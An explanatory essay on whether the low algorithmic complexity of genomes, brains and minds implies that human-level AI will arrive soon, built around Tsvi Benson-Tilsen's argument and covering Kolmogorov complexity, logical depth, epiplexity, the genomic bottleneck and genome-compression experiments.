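# The algorithmic complexity of minds, brains and organisms, and whether human-level minds should be expected by default

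## The argument and the dispute it belongs to

The algorithmic complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs it on some fixed computer. A large, intricate object can have low algorithmic complexity, because a short program can run for a long time and produce a lot of output. Human beings seem to be an example. A person's inherited DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information, less than many downloaded films. Given an egg cell and a womb, a body grows from it, with a brain that can learn languages and do physics.

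AI forecasters disagree about what a short recipe for a mind would imply. Perhaps engineers, or the learning programs they run, would have little to find and would find it soon. But the length of a recipe may be a poor guide to how hard it is to discover, in which case human-level AI could still take decades of new ideas.

### Basic terms

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, a 0 or a 1. Eight bits make a byte, and a billion bytes make a gigabyte. DNA is a long double strand of units called base pairs. Each base pair can take four forms, so two bits are enough to record it. An organism's genome is its full DNA sequence. One copy of the human genome has about three billion base pairs, so it takes about six billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes, to record without compression.

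A human brain has tens of billions of neurons, the cells that carry signals through it, and something like a hundred trillion synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another. It therefore has thousands of times more synapses than the genome has bits. Experience changes the strengths of synapses, and neuroscientists think these changes store much of what a person learns.

A neural network, in the AI sense, is a program loosely modelled on this arrangement. Many simple units pass numbers to one another, and each connection multiplies the number it carries by a weight. Training adjusts the weights. In the most common method, gradient descent, the computer runs the network on some examples, measures the error, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce it, makes those changes, and repeats the process a very large number of times. A learning algorithm is any procedure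 by which a brain or a program changes itself in response to data. Large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots, learn mostly by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Their learning algorithm takes up little code, but they have billions of weights. So short instructions can produce a rich result in machines as well as in animals, although LLMs also receive a huge amount of human writing.

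### Benson-Tilsen's argument

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen writes about the risks of AI on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, under the handle TsviBT. In early 2025, in the comments under his own essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he answered a reader named Nick Tarleton, who had found it bizarre to suppose that the missing ideas would take several decades to arrive. Four sentences of Benson-Tilsen's answer concern the complexity of minds. Set out as premises, they come to this:

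1. Strong minds are the most structurally rich things there are. A strong mind is one that can work out new things without a fixed limit, as humanity does. Structural richness means having many different, interlocking, non-random parts. (See "Algorithmic complexity and structural richness are different things".)
2. Their richness does not make strong minds algorithmically complex. (See the same section, and "How much of a brain the genome can specify".)
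3. Brains are less algorithmically complex than whole organisms. (See "Whether brains are simpler than organisms, and minds simpler than brains".)
4. The aspects of a brain that matter for having a mind are considerably simpler than the actual brain. (See the same section as for the third premise.)
5. It is nonetheless odd to expect to make such an object "by default", that is, without anyone first understanding how it works. (See "What it means to expect a mind 'by default'" for the phrase itself. The sections on hard-to-find programs, evolution, synthetic life and training weigh the reasons for and against.)

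The original remark was looser than this numbered version. Benson-Tilsen called these points "quick comments" and admitted that he had not yet properly addressed Tarleton's question. He considered it obvious that brains are simpler than organisms, but only presumed that the relevant aspects are simpler than the brain. He stated his conclusion as an impression: "it just seems weird to me to expect to make such an object".

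The first four premises do not entail the fifth, and three of them help the other side because each shrinks what someone has to find. Support for the fifth comes from the richness of minds and from a comparison with synthetic biology, where researchers have put a chemically assembled genome into a cell but copied most of its sequence from existing life. A critic could accept the first four premises and reject the fifth, but would still need a reason to think that a short program for a mind is easy to find, because being short does not by itself make it so.

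The premises also don't establish how complex a mind is. If a mind is simpler than a brain and a brain is simpler than an organism, the organism's genome provides at best an upper bound, and 750 megabytes is a high one. At about a megabyte of text per book, a learning algorithm could fit on one page or fill several hundred volumes and still be less complex than an organism. Those two possibilities would lead to very different research programmes.

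Tarleton replied in mid-2025 that the comparison with building an organism from scratch fails because AI developers can use training data. He added that learning processes have already created rich structure out of proportion to the understanding that went into them. He saw no way to put a strong lower bound on how much more powerful a learning process would have to be to produce a strong mind, and his observations so far suggested "less than I would have guessed".

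### The 2023 essay and its forecasts

The comment assumes a picture of AI research that TsviBT had laid out on 8 July 2023. By AGI (artificial general intelligence) he means something that affects the world the way humanity does, by figuring out how to figure things out, figuring out a great deal that way, and using the results to make powerful artifacts. He notes that a much narrower system could also transform the world, such as one that only searched for ways to build objects atom by atom, but he does not count it as AGI. Because his definition is so demanding, his dates are not directly comparable with forecasts of AI that can do most office work or pass some set of tests.

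TsviBT describes a "conceptual AGI" view, which holds that humanity will first make AGI by combining some set of significant ideas about intelligence, such as gradient descent, search, probability distributions and universal computation (the idea that a single machine can run any program). On this view, such ideas depend largely on a few people doing original thinking about what intelligence is, and many of the insights have to come in sequence because people need the earlier ones to see the later ones. The view is compatible with AGI next year, since researchers may already have every idea they need and only have to combine them. TsviBT also claims, "though not super strongly", that some ideas are still missing.

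The conceptual view, if correct, weakens a common argument from computing power. Carl Shulman, whom TsviBT quotes from an interview, observed that the computation spent on machine learning had been growing four times as fast as it did for most of the history of AI. Researchers are therefore moving through the range of possible resource inputs unusually quickly, he argued, so if AGI needs some particular quantity of inputs, the chance of reaching it in any one year is unusually high. TsviBT accepts this inference only if all the necessary inputs are growing. On the conceptual view, one of them is original thought about intelligence, which he thinks is growing only somewhat. He argues that many of the new researchers think alike, and that many of them work on enlarging, applying and varying the field's existing ideas. Adding people also does little to speed up insights that must come one after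 another.

His probabilities follow loosely from this. He gave a 3% to 10% chance of AGI arriving within 10 to 15 years of the essay (by 2033 to 2038), and another 40% to 45% to roughly the next 45 years. These add up to 43% to 55% by about 2080, which fits his stated median of about 2075. The rest is a long tail for worlds in which civilization collapses, AGI turns out to be extremely hard, or people agree for a long time not to build it. He would have put the 3% to 10% estimate even lower if he had not allowed for his own model being wrong.

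TsviBT himself questions how seriously to take these numbers. He calls them "butt-numbers" and says that he has almost no idea how much more understanding AGI requires, except that the field does not seem to be there yet. A single probability also combines things he has a model of with things he has no model of, such as how many people will be doing original research in fifteen years. Tarleton found it hard to see how the near-term probability could be so small if the claim that ideas are missing is not a strong one. One possible answer is that people can have all the ingredients and still take a long time to combine them. But then the delay comes from the difficulty of combining them, and the number of missing ideas matters less than the essay suggests.

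The success of LLMs changed Benson-Tilsen's views less than it changed many others', though he thought it should somewhat shorten people's AI timelines. He also described a "missing update". When a program does something impressive, an observer can conclude that the program is more generally intelligent than expected, but should also conclude that the task required less general intelligence than expected. He argued that people tend to draw only the first conclusion. Tarleton accepted this correction but still thought the record favoured his side, because so much capability had come from so little conceptual progress. Benson-Tilsen guessed that most of their disagreement came from how they read the evidence, and less of it from their starting assumptions.

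Benson-Tilsen wrote in an early 2025 review of the essay that he still basically agreed with all of it. When another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, pressed him to name things that AGI could do but that he did not expect from AI systems soon, he gave three: coming up unaided with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, doing insightful science unaided, and matching the LLMs of the time with 1/300 of the training data. He added that training a small network on the internal activity of a large one would not count as the third, because the small network would be getting the large one's learning second-hand.

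In the exchange with Tarleton, he said he would argue strongly for only two claims about dates. One was that anyone whose median is around 2029 is overconfident or knows something decisive that he does not. The other was that the same is true of anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2029 below 0.05%. When later asked whether his timelines were still as long as in the essay, he said his median was "definitely at least after 2035", assuming no pause in research. He gave no new central date to replace 2075.

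The disagreement affects what people should work on now. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a July 2025 dialogue with Abram Demski, Benson-Tilsen said he argues about timelines because he thinks people trying to reduce existential risk put too much effort into plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years, and too little into plans that need longer.

### Turing's child machine

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing introduced the imitation game, in which a machine answers typed questions and tries to pass for a human being. He guessed that a machine would need to store no more than about a billion binary digits to play the game satisfactorily, and then asked how anyone would fill such a store. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he reckoned that about sixty workers could do the job in fifty years of steady work if none of their work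 had to be thrown away. His arithmetic holds up, since sixty people working every day for fifty years would put in about 1.1 million days and write about 1.1 billion digits.

This estimate converts length into labour at a fixed rate. It includes the time the workers would spend writing, but not the time they would spend finding out what to write, including on work that ended up in the wastepaper basket.

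Turing wanted a quicker method, and proposed to program a child's mind and then educate it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped the mechanism was so slight that something like it could be easily programmed. He expected the education to take about as much work as a human child's does. In present-day terms, he was betting on a short learning algorithm plus a lot of data. He went directly from "little mechanism" to "easily programmed", a step Benson-Tilsen declines to take.

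Turing did not rely entirely on this hope. He wrote that one could not expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a way to fix it. How much faster depends on how often the experimenter can trace the cause, which requires some understanding of how the machine learns.

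## Algorithmic complexity and structural richness are different things

Turing's billion binary digits were a guess at the length of a program that sixty people might write. Algorithmic complexity is a stricter measure because it is the length of the shortest program that would do the same thing, whether or not anyone has found it. Benson-Tilsen's first two premises rely on the difference between algorithmic complexity and structural richness. According to them, strong minds are extremely rich in structure, but this does not by itself make them algorithmically complex.

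### The shortest program

Any digital file is a string, a finite row of 0s and 1s. The algorithmic complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. The program runs on a fixed universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest such program when the computer also receives the string y as input. If x and y are the same book, a short program can copy the input, so K(x|x) is tiny even when K(x) is large.

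Three strings, each a million bits long, show what K measures. The pi string consists of the first million binary digits of pi. The coin string records a million tosses of a fair coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The automaton row comes from a cellular automaton, a line of cells that all change at once, at each step, under one fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell holds a 0 or a 1, and its next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, and a rule sets the next value for each, so there are 256 rules, numbered from 0 to 255. The automaton row is the final state of a million cells, joined in a ring, that start with the pi string and follow rule 54 for a million steps.

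A program of a few hundred characters can compute pi, so K is at most a few thousand bits for the pi string. For the automaton row, the program also needs a few lines to apply the rule, 8 bits to specify the rule, and about 20 bits to specify the number of steps, which still totals a few thousand bits. If the computer already has the pi string as input, the program needs only the extra lines and those 28 or so bits.

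The coin string almost certainly has no short program. A program can always contain the string in full, which takes slightly more than a million bits, but there are too few shorter programs to produce every possible string. Programs at least 20 bits shorter than the string can produce only about one in a million of the possible strings.

So K is hundreds of times higher for the coin string than for the other two, even though the coin string has no meaningful structure. In *Complexity in the Universe*, the physicist Charles Bennett concludes that algorithmic information is best understood as a measure of randomness. An organised object usually has less of it than a random string of the same length, because having to function or carry meaning constrains the object. On his account, the algorithmic information in a genome reflects how far the need to survive leaves the sequence undetermined,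 including "frozen accidents", features that could just as well have evolved differently.

The length of any program that prints x is an upper limit on K(x). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity*, points out that ordinary compression software gives useful upper limits. For example, researchers have measured the similarity of two DNA sequences by checking how much less space they take when compressed together than when compressed separately. But these limits can be far above K(x). Gauvrit, Zenil and Tegnér (2015), in *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition*, note that standard compressors detect only statistical regularities such as repetition, and so miss the process that generates the digits of pi. A compressor would leave the pi string at about a million bits, the same as the coin string.

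No program can compute K exactly for every string. If one could, a program shorter than a million bits could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with K above a million. That is a contradiction, because a string with K above a million can't be printed by a program that short. A computer can still run all programs side by side and record the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This length falls over time and eventually reaches K(x), but nobody can tell in general when it has, because some shorter programs will still be running and no general method can determine which will ever stop.

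A reader of Aaronson's blog took this as a sign that K is ill-defined. He asked whether K had dropped for Feigenbaum's constants, two numbers from chaos theory, when mathematicians learned how to calculate them. Aaronson replied that K had been small all along and only people's knowledge had changed. Likewise, an insight about intelligence could reveal a shorter program for a mind without changing the mind's K.

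Lower limits are much harder to establish. Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that every formal system of mathematics has some number L such that it cannot prove K(x) > L for any particular string x, even though nearly all strings have K above L. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) states that L is often no more than a few thousand on typical machines. A proof that a mind needs even a megabyte of program is therefore unlikely. Evidence that a particular object has high K has to be statistical, as it is for the coin string.

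K also depends on the choice of computer, but only to a limited extent. Any universal computer can imitate any other if its program begins with an emulator, which is code that makes it behave like the other machine. The values of K on two universal computers therefore differ by at most a constant C that depends on the computers and not on the string, a result known as the invariance theorem. C becomes negligible for strings that are complex enough. But it can be arbitrarily large, as Gauvrit and colleagues stress, and for short strings the choice of computer can determine the answer.

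### Measures of richness

Several researchers have looked for a quantity that is low for coin tosses and simple repetition but high for organisms, books and other organised things. The table compares four such quantities with K.

| Measure | What it counts | Pi string | Coin string | Automaton row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic complexity, K | Length of the shortest program | Low | High | Low |
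| Logical depth | Running time of the shortest and nearly shortest programs | Modest | Low | High, unless there is a shortcut |
| Sophistication | Length of the pattern, with unlimited time to compute it | Low | Low | Low |
| Effective complexity | Length of a description of the regularities someone considers relevant | Low | Low | Depends on which regularities count |
| Epiplexity | Length of the best model that runs within a time limit | Low | Low | High on a small computing budget, low on a large one |

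Bennett recommends logical depth. He imagines a computer running random programs, each bit set by a coin toss, so that short programs come up far more often than long ones. A string x is "t deep with b bits confidence" if, among the runs that print x, fewer than one in 2^b finish within t steps. Anyone who says that such a string arose within t steps is therefore claiming a coincidence less likely than b tails in a row. The definition includes nearly shortest programs as well as the shortest one because a program a few bits longer may be enormously faster.

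The string of coin tosses is shallow because the program that quotes it runs fast and is about as short as any that prints it. Bennett's example from pi is the second million digits. They may be deep, since a small, slow program prints them and no small, fast one is known, but nobody has proved it. "Slow" is relative, as an ordinary computer now calculates a million digits within seconds.

Simulating the automaton row directly takes a million steps on a million cells, or a trillion updates. Whether there is a quicker way depends on the rule. Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so at each step the whole pattern moves one cell to the right and flips. After a million steps on a ring of a million cells, the pattern is back where it started, so a program can skip the simulation. Stephen Wolfram argues in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that much of the world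 has no such general shortcut, and that the only general way to find out what a system will do is to run its rules. He calls this computational irreducibility. He also argues that every irreducible system contains "pockets" where some simplifying feature lets an observer jump ahead, and that brains survive by using them.

Depth suits living things in one respect, since Bennett shows that a deep object cannot quickly arise from a shallow one. He counts a fossil as deep because it is plausible only as a by-product of long evolution. An old rock may not be deep if a computer could quickly reproduce its uneventful history. But depth depends on the length of the computation, not on whether the result has parts. Rule 30 produces rows that look like coin tosses. If there is no shortcut for computing them, the millionth row is deep too, although an observer would find nothing in it that resembles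 an organ or an idea.

Bennett also considered mutual information, which is closer to the idea of interlocking parts. It is the number of bits saved by describing two parts together instead of separately. Two cells from opposite ends of an animal have a lot of mutual information because both contain the same genome. He rejected the measure because smashing glass with a hammer also creates a lot of mutual information. The fracture surfaces match atom for atom, but the fragments are not organised in any interesting way.

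Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel introduced in 1988, separates the pattern in a string from its random part. In a simple version, the pattern of a string x is a set S of strings in which x is a typical member. This means that, given S, no description of x is much shorter than its number in a list of the members. In symbols, K(x|S) > log₂|S| − c, where |S| is the number of members and c is a small allowance. The sophistication of x is the lowest K(S) among all sets in which x is typical.

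For the coin string, S can be the set of all million-bit strings, which has a very short description. For the pi string and the automaton row, S can contain just the string itself, so K(S) is only a few thousand bits. All three strings therefore have low sophistication.

Sophistication can miss apparent complexity because the program for S may run for any length of time. In an example from Finzi and colleagues, two mixing fluids form extremely complicated swirls, but a short program with unlimited time could reproduce them from suitable starting data. Strings with high sophistication exist, but by Chaitin's theorem no one can prove that a particular string is one of them. The best programs for such strings also have running times that grow faster than any computable function of the sophistication. A physical process that starts simply, with or without some random input, and finishes in a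 reasonable time is therefore unlikely to produce one.

In 1996 the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed effective complexity, the length of a concise description of an object's regularities, leaving out its random details. The coin string has almost no regularities to describe. The pi string has a short description for someone who recognises pi, but looks like the coin string to someone who only counts digits. For the automaton row, the description could be a few lines stating the rule or a long catalogue of the row's patterns.

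That freedom of choice is the main defect, and Aaronson illustrates it with a closely related method, which measures the structure in a picture of cream mixing into coffee by blurring the picture and taking K of the result. K is low for the separate layers at the start and the uniform brown at the end, and higher for the swirls in between, as it should be. But suppose we take a highly structured string and replace every 0 with 01 and every 1 with 10. Every stretch of the new string contains almost equal numbers of 0s and 1s, so blurring it removes the structure and leaves a uniform grey. Someone who knows about the encoding can choose a better blur, but that knowledge has to come from outside the measure. Researchers studying a brain might similarly disagree about whether to count its wiring as the relevant regularity or only what the person can do.

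Epiplexity, the 2026 proposal by Finzi and colleagues, builds the observer's limits into the definition. Instead of a single string it applies to a source X that produces strings with certain probabilities. A model is a program P that can assign a probability to any string, and generate strings of its own, within a time limit T. Its total cost is its own length plus the average number of bits still needed to record a string with the help of its predictions:

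|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X))

The best model has the lowest total. The length of that model is the epiplexity of X, and the remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to an observer with that much computing time.

A source of coin tosses has almost no epiplexity, because the best model is a very short program that assigns every outcome the same probability. By the same definition, the pi string has little epiplexity at any time budget, because an observer with enough time to compute pi needs only a short program, and one without enough time has to treat the digits as coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove a similar result for cryptographic pseudorandom generators, which are short programs that stretch a small random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. The output has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and nearly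 constant epiplexity.

They tested cellular automata by training language-model networks to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps, given a random starting row. Under rule 15, the networks soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so the data had high entropy and no measurable epiplexity. Under rule 54, they kept improving as they received more computing power, and the estimated epiplexity was high. Rule 54 produces gliders, small patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways. A network that lacks the computing power to simulate every step can still predict a good deal by learning how gliders behave.

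In a further experiment with rule 54, the team also let networks work through the intermediate steps one at a time. Above a certain amount of compute, this method worked better and the epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because the network had learned the short rule and no longer needed a catalogue of gliders. The same reasoning applies to the automaton row of a million steps, although that is far beyond anything in these experiments.

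So an object has no single epiplexity, because the value depends on the time limit and on what the observer already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a program that learns about market crises from a simulator. If the program also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the simulated data can fall sharply. Epiplexity is also difficult to measure, because nobody can search through all possible programs. Finzi and colleagues instead train neural networks and estimate how much information the networks absorb. Their quick method typically gives figures several times larger than their rigorous one, though the two mostly rank datasets in the same order. Other researchers have developed an approximation that a computer can optimise directly, and *Compositional Objectives* (2026) analyses it. So far, the theory guarantees only a modest amount of structure. Under standard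 cryptographic assumptions, there are sources whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the string's length.

### Whether a mind can be both rich and simple

If Benson-Tilsen's first two premises are both true, richness must be able to exceed K by a wide margin. Sophistication cannot, because a set containing only x always qualifies as a pattern for x, so the sophistication of x is never much greater than K(x). Effective complexity has a similar upper bound if a short program can extract the relevant regularities from x. If a short program, together with some chance events, produces minds, then the set of all minds it can produce has a short description. Each of these minds is a typical member of that set, so each has low sophistication, however intricate it is.

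Logical depth and epiplexity can both be large when K is small. Epiplexity fits "many different, interlocking, non-random parts" better, because random details don't increase it, while each new kind of part that helps with prediction increases it by making the best model longer. A dead brain would have about as much logical depth as a living one. Bennett accepts this because he wanted to measure structure, not function.

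Nobody has measured the epiplexity of a mind, but some indirect evidence suggests it would be high. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, started with the rules of the game and a learning algorithm, both easy to describe, and ended up with megabytes of learned weights. Finzi and colleagues also found that web text has more epiplexity than the same amount of chess data, and that chess data has more than small images, where over 99% of the information was random. People wrote the text, and a program that predicts it well has to model some of what the writers knew. This evidence supports the claim that minds are rich, but to show that they are the richest things there are, someone would have to compare them with forests, economies and whole animals, which no one has done. The claim that minds are the richest may be partly true by definition, since a mind with no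 fixed limit on what it can work out also has no fixed limit on the structure it can acquire.

The second premise makes better sense as a claim about the simplest program that would produce some strong mind. It cannot be about the exact brain state of a particular adult. If accidents of growth and experience contributed just one random bit for every thousand synapses, a brain with a hundred trillion synapses would contain 100 billion random bits, or 12.5 gigabytes, far more than its genome. The simplest program wouldn't need to reproduce anyone's accidents, because it could generate substitutes from a short seed, as a pseudorandom generator does.

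If a program f turns an input x into f(x), then K(f(x)) is at most K(x) + K(f) plus a constant. Growth and learning can therefore build up any amount of visible structure without raising K above what the program and its inputs contribute, which supports the premise. But experience is one of those inputs, so the premise holds only if some strong mind could develop from experience that itself has a fairly short description.

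A low K might still be of no practical use, because K ignores running time. The shortest program for a mind could simulate a small universe until intelligent life evolves and then pick out one of its inhabitants, but that would take too long for any engineer to run. Human development is better evidence that a short program can also be practical, since it takes about twenty years.

### The comparison with Microsoft Word

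Microsoft Word takes up 2.1 gigabytes. The two copies of the genome in a human cell come to about 1.55 gigabytes, and if natural selection maintains only a tenth of the sequence, the useful part is about 155 megabytes. If these sizes are directly comparable, a human being is simpler than Microsoft Word, and organisms differ from human technology mainly in how much they do with very little code.

The first problem with the comparison is that Word's developers had no reason to keep the program short. Versions from the early 1990s did less, but they fit on roughly ten floppy disks, or about 15 megabytes. File size is only an upper limit on K, and two upper limits don't show which quantity is larger. The file sizes are consistent with a K of 5 megabytes for Word and 50 megabytes for a human being.

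Critics also object that a genome does nothing without a cell to read it. Someone with a human DNA sequence and no egg cell could not grow a person. Word needs a reader as well, in the form of an operating system and a processor, so the two file sizes belong to different languages. Leaving aside accidents and experience, a program that produced a human body on an ordinary computer would have a length limited by a sum:

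K(body) ≤ K(genome) + K(egg cell and womb | genome) + K(laws of chemistry and physics) + a constant

The middle term is conditional because much of the information about the cell is already in the genome, which encodes the proteins that build the next generation of egg cells. Similarly, a compiler, the program that translates code for a machine, can be written in the language it translates. Its code describes it completely, but a working copy is needed to translate that code the first time. Nobody has calculated the middle term for a human being. The laws of physics are compact, and although a simulation based on them would be impossibly slow, K does not depend on speed.

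The choice of computer doesn't change which of two strings is more complex if their complexities differ by more than the combined length of the emulators needed to translate in both directions. K is nearly a million bits, or about 125 kilobytes, higher for the coin string than for the pi string. If each emulator takes 10 kilobytes, changing the computer can alter that difference by at most 20 kilobytes, so the coin string is still more complex. The useful part of the genome is about 1.9 gigabytes smaller than the Word file. If a description of the egg cell and womb, plus a simulator for the chemistry, takes less than that, the complete program for a body is still shorter than the file. That seems likely, though nobody has written such a program. The genome's need for a cell is therefore a less serious problem for the comparison than the lack of any attempt to make Word as short as possible.

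When programs are short, the choice of computer can determine the measured complexity. Solving a set of linear equations takes one line in a language with built-in matrix algebra but a much longer program in plain BASIC. A commenter on Aaronson's post described an extreme case in which someone adds a command that prints Feigenbaum's constants, and the shortest program for them becomes that one command. Aaronson granted that dependence on the choice of machine is a legitimate criticism.

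The same criticism applies to any claim that the learning algorithm behind human intelligence would fit on one page. A page holds about three kilobytes, and almost any algorithm will fit if the language has built-in commands for the hard parts. AI researchers already have programming libraries, gradient descent, trained networks and a great deal of human writing, so the quantity closest to their problem is K(mind | what they already have). It cannot be much larger than K(mind), and it may be far smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

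## How much of a brain the genome can specify

The genome is the only part of the recipe for a human being whose length anyone has measured. Its size limits the complexity of a brain's innate design, meaning what inheritance specifies before experience, but not the complexity of the brain's state, which also depends on learning and accidents of growth.

### From base pairs to megabytes

One copy of the human genome has roughly 3.1 billion base pairs, which come to 775 megabytes at two bits each. Much of this sequence can change without affecting anyone's survival. Geneticists find such stretches by comparing species and looking for places where mutations have built up as fast as chance alone would produce them, which means natural selection has not been removing any. Only around a tenth of the genome has changed more slowly than that, so selection seems to maintain about 78 megabytes. A program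 for a human being could fill in the rest with arbitrary letters generated from a short seed. The share that selection maintains may be somewhat higher, because the comparison can miss DNA that keeps its function while its letters change.

This is also why you can't tell much about an animal from the raw size of its genome. According to the genome sizes listed in *Information content of human intelligence and life* (Smith, 2006), a lungfish has about thirty times as much DNA as a human, and a zebrafish has over four times as much as a pufferfish.

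Compression shortens the useful part further. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and the genetic code has 64 three-letter words for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so many different DNA sequences produce the same protein. Smith compressed the protein sequences of a small bacterium, *Mycoplasma genitalium*, with a standard compressor, and the bacterium's raw genome was 1.39 times as large as the resulting file. The same ratio would reduce 78 megabytes to about 56. The ratio may not apply to human DNA, since much of what selection maintains there controls when genes are active and doesn't encode proteins. Still, the innate design of the whole body, including the brain, probably takes up tens of megabytes.

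### Wiring lists and wiring rules

A wiring list would name the target of every synapse. Picking out one neuron from 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a list of the human brain's 100 trillion synapses would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, or about 460 terabytes, as Zador (2019) calculates in *A critique of pure learning*. The entire genome is about 600,000 times too small to hold this list, even with nothing set aside for the rest of the body. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate that the cortex alone, the folded outer layer of the brain, would need at least 10^15 bits. A mouse brain would need at least 10 terabytes, according to Kerstjens, Michel and Douglas (2022) in *Constructive connectomics*.

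The genome of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, by contrast, has room to list every connection between neurons. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table of which ones connect to which has about 91,000 entries and takes up 11 kilobytes at one bit per entry. Its genome of about 100 million base pairs can hold 25 megabytes, over two thousand times as much. The wiring is also largely the same from worm to worm within an inbred strain, and Zador treats the worm as a case in which the genome can encode a lookup table. But the worm may not use one. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (Barabási, Beynon and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work that derived part of the worm's wiring from rules about which genes its neurons express.

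A mammal's genome is too small to list every connection in its brain, so it must contain rules for wiring the brain instead. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. Very short rules can produce networks of any size. For example, connecting every neuron to its four nearest neighbours produces a grid, though Zador notes that this would probably not be a very interesting nervous system. Real brains seem to repeat modules, and neuroscientists have long speculated that the mammalian cortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit.

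The rules have to produce more than repetition, because animals are born able to do specific things. A colt walks within hours of birth and a spider hatches ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still grow up to dig like their biological parents. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour is innate and that inherited wiring provides a scaffolding for the rest. Rats, for instance, have an innate tendency to form maps out of place cells, neurons that become active when the animal is in a particular spot. A rat pup forms such a map the first time it explores an open space, though it has to learn the contents of each map.

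Kerstjens and colleagues propose that a few megabytes of rules could guide billions of axons, the long fibres through which neurons reach their targets, largely because cell division leaves patterns of gene expression that axons can follow. When a cell in the embryo divides, its daughters express roughly the same genes as their mother and usually stay close to each other. After many divisions, the brain therefore consists of regions nested within regions, each with a pattern of gene expression inherited from a common ancestor cell. A growing axon could find a distant target without instructions for its particular route, by moving towards tissue that matches the pattern of each earlier ancestor in turn and then following the patterns down another branch of the family tree.

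The team found nested regions of this kind in an atlas that covers about 2,000 genes in the mouse brain, from embryonic day 11 to eight weeks after birth. In simulations on the same data, axons reached specific targets over long distances. The simulations show that the mechanism could work, but not that living axons use it.

Nachev, Rees and Frackowiak (2019), in *Lost in translation*, compare 6 billion bits of genome with about 10^14 bits for the brain before birth (one bit per synapse). They infer that much of the brain's functional architecture must differ between people, because the genome lacks the information to make it the same. In their view, development starts from randomness, which feedback then shapes into order. The inference doesn't follow from the numbers, because a long list of synapses can have low algorithmic complexity, as the first million digits of pi do. A short rule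 followed exactly would give everyone identical wiring.

Nachev and colleagues' biological evidence is better. About half of developing neurons die before adulthood, and which ones survive depends on conditions during growth. They also cite research on a circuit of about 30 neurons that drives the lobster's gut. Different settings of these neurons can produce the same rhythm in different animals, and even in one animal at different times. So the genome probably doesn't determine the exact wiring, and it may not need to.

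### Growing a large network from a small one

Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested whether a short description can produce a network that works before it has learned anything. They used a large artificial neural network, which does the task, to represent the brain, and a small one to represent the genome. Each unit in the large network has a label of 0s and 1s, which represents the molecules on a neuron's surface. The small network takes the labels of two units and outputs the weight of the connection between them, so running it on every pair sets all the weights in the large network.

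The team trained the large network briefly on the task, trained the small network to reproduce the resulting weights, and then replaced the large network's weights with the small network's approximations of them. For handwritten digits, they repeated this cycle 500 times. They then measured how well the large network performed using the weights the small network generated, with no further training.

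| Task | Compression | Accuracy before further training | Accuracy of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Both tasks have ten categories, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. The digit network had 636,010 parameters (adjustable numbers), and the small networks that generated it had 1,973 and 613. Shuffling the generated weights reduced accuracy to chance, so the arrangement of the weights mattered, not only their range of values. But the shuffled network still learned markedly faster than an ordinary untrained one, so part of the benefit came from the range of values.

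In the video game *BeamRider*, a network generated from about 3,500 times fewer parameters played almost as well from the start as a trained one. For a simulated cheetah learning to run, performance was excellent at 4.9-fold compression and declined modestly beyond that. Cheetahs with uncompressed networks often learned to tumble along on their heads or slide on their backs, while those with compressed networks ran normally. When Shuvaev and colleagues raised gravity by half, both kinds did poorly at first, but those with compressed networks adapted much sooner. The researchers suggest that a limited genome may be an advantage because it is too small to encode tricks that depend on accidental details.

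The team had also hoped that the small network would pick up features useful for other tasks. It didn't for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format as the digits. A network that started with the compressed digit weights learned to sort clothes somewhat more slowly than one that started with random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. Compressed CIFAR-10 weights did help with photographs of house numbers, and they worked as well as a full copy of the original weights. On their own task, networks with compressed weights started at a higher level but then improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached that level. This matters for minds because an engineer who wants a short program for a strong mind needs one that learns well, which is different from a compressed set of innate skills.

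The experiments also achieved far less compression than a human genome needs, between five-fold and a few thousand-fold rather than several hundred thousand-fold. Removing unneeded connections would not be enough, since Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that a list of the cortex's sparse connections would still take about 260 terabytes. They point out that the minimum size of their generating network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, but that is the size needed to tell the neurons apart, and it could still be too small to make them do anything useful.

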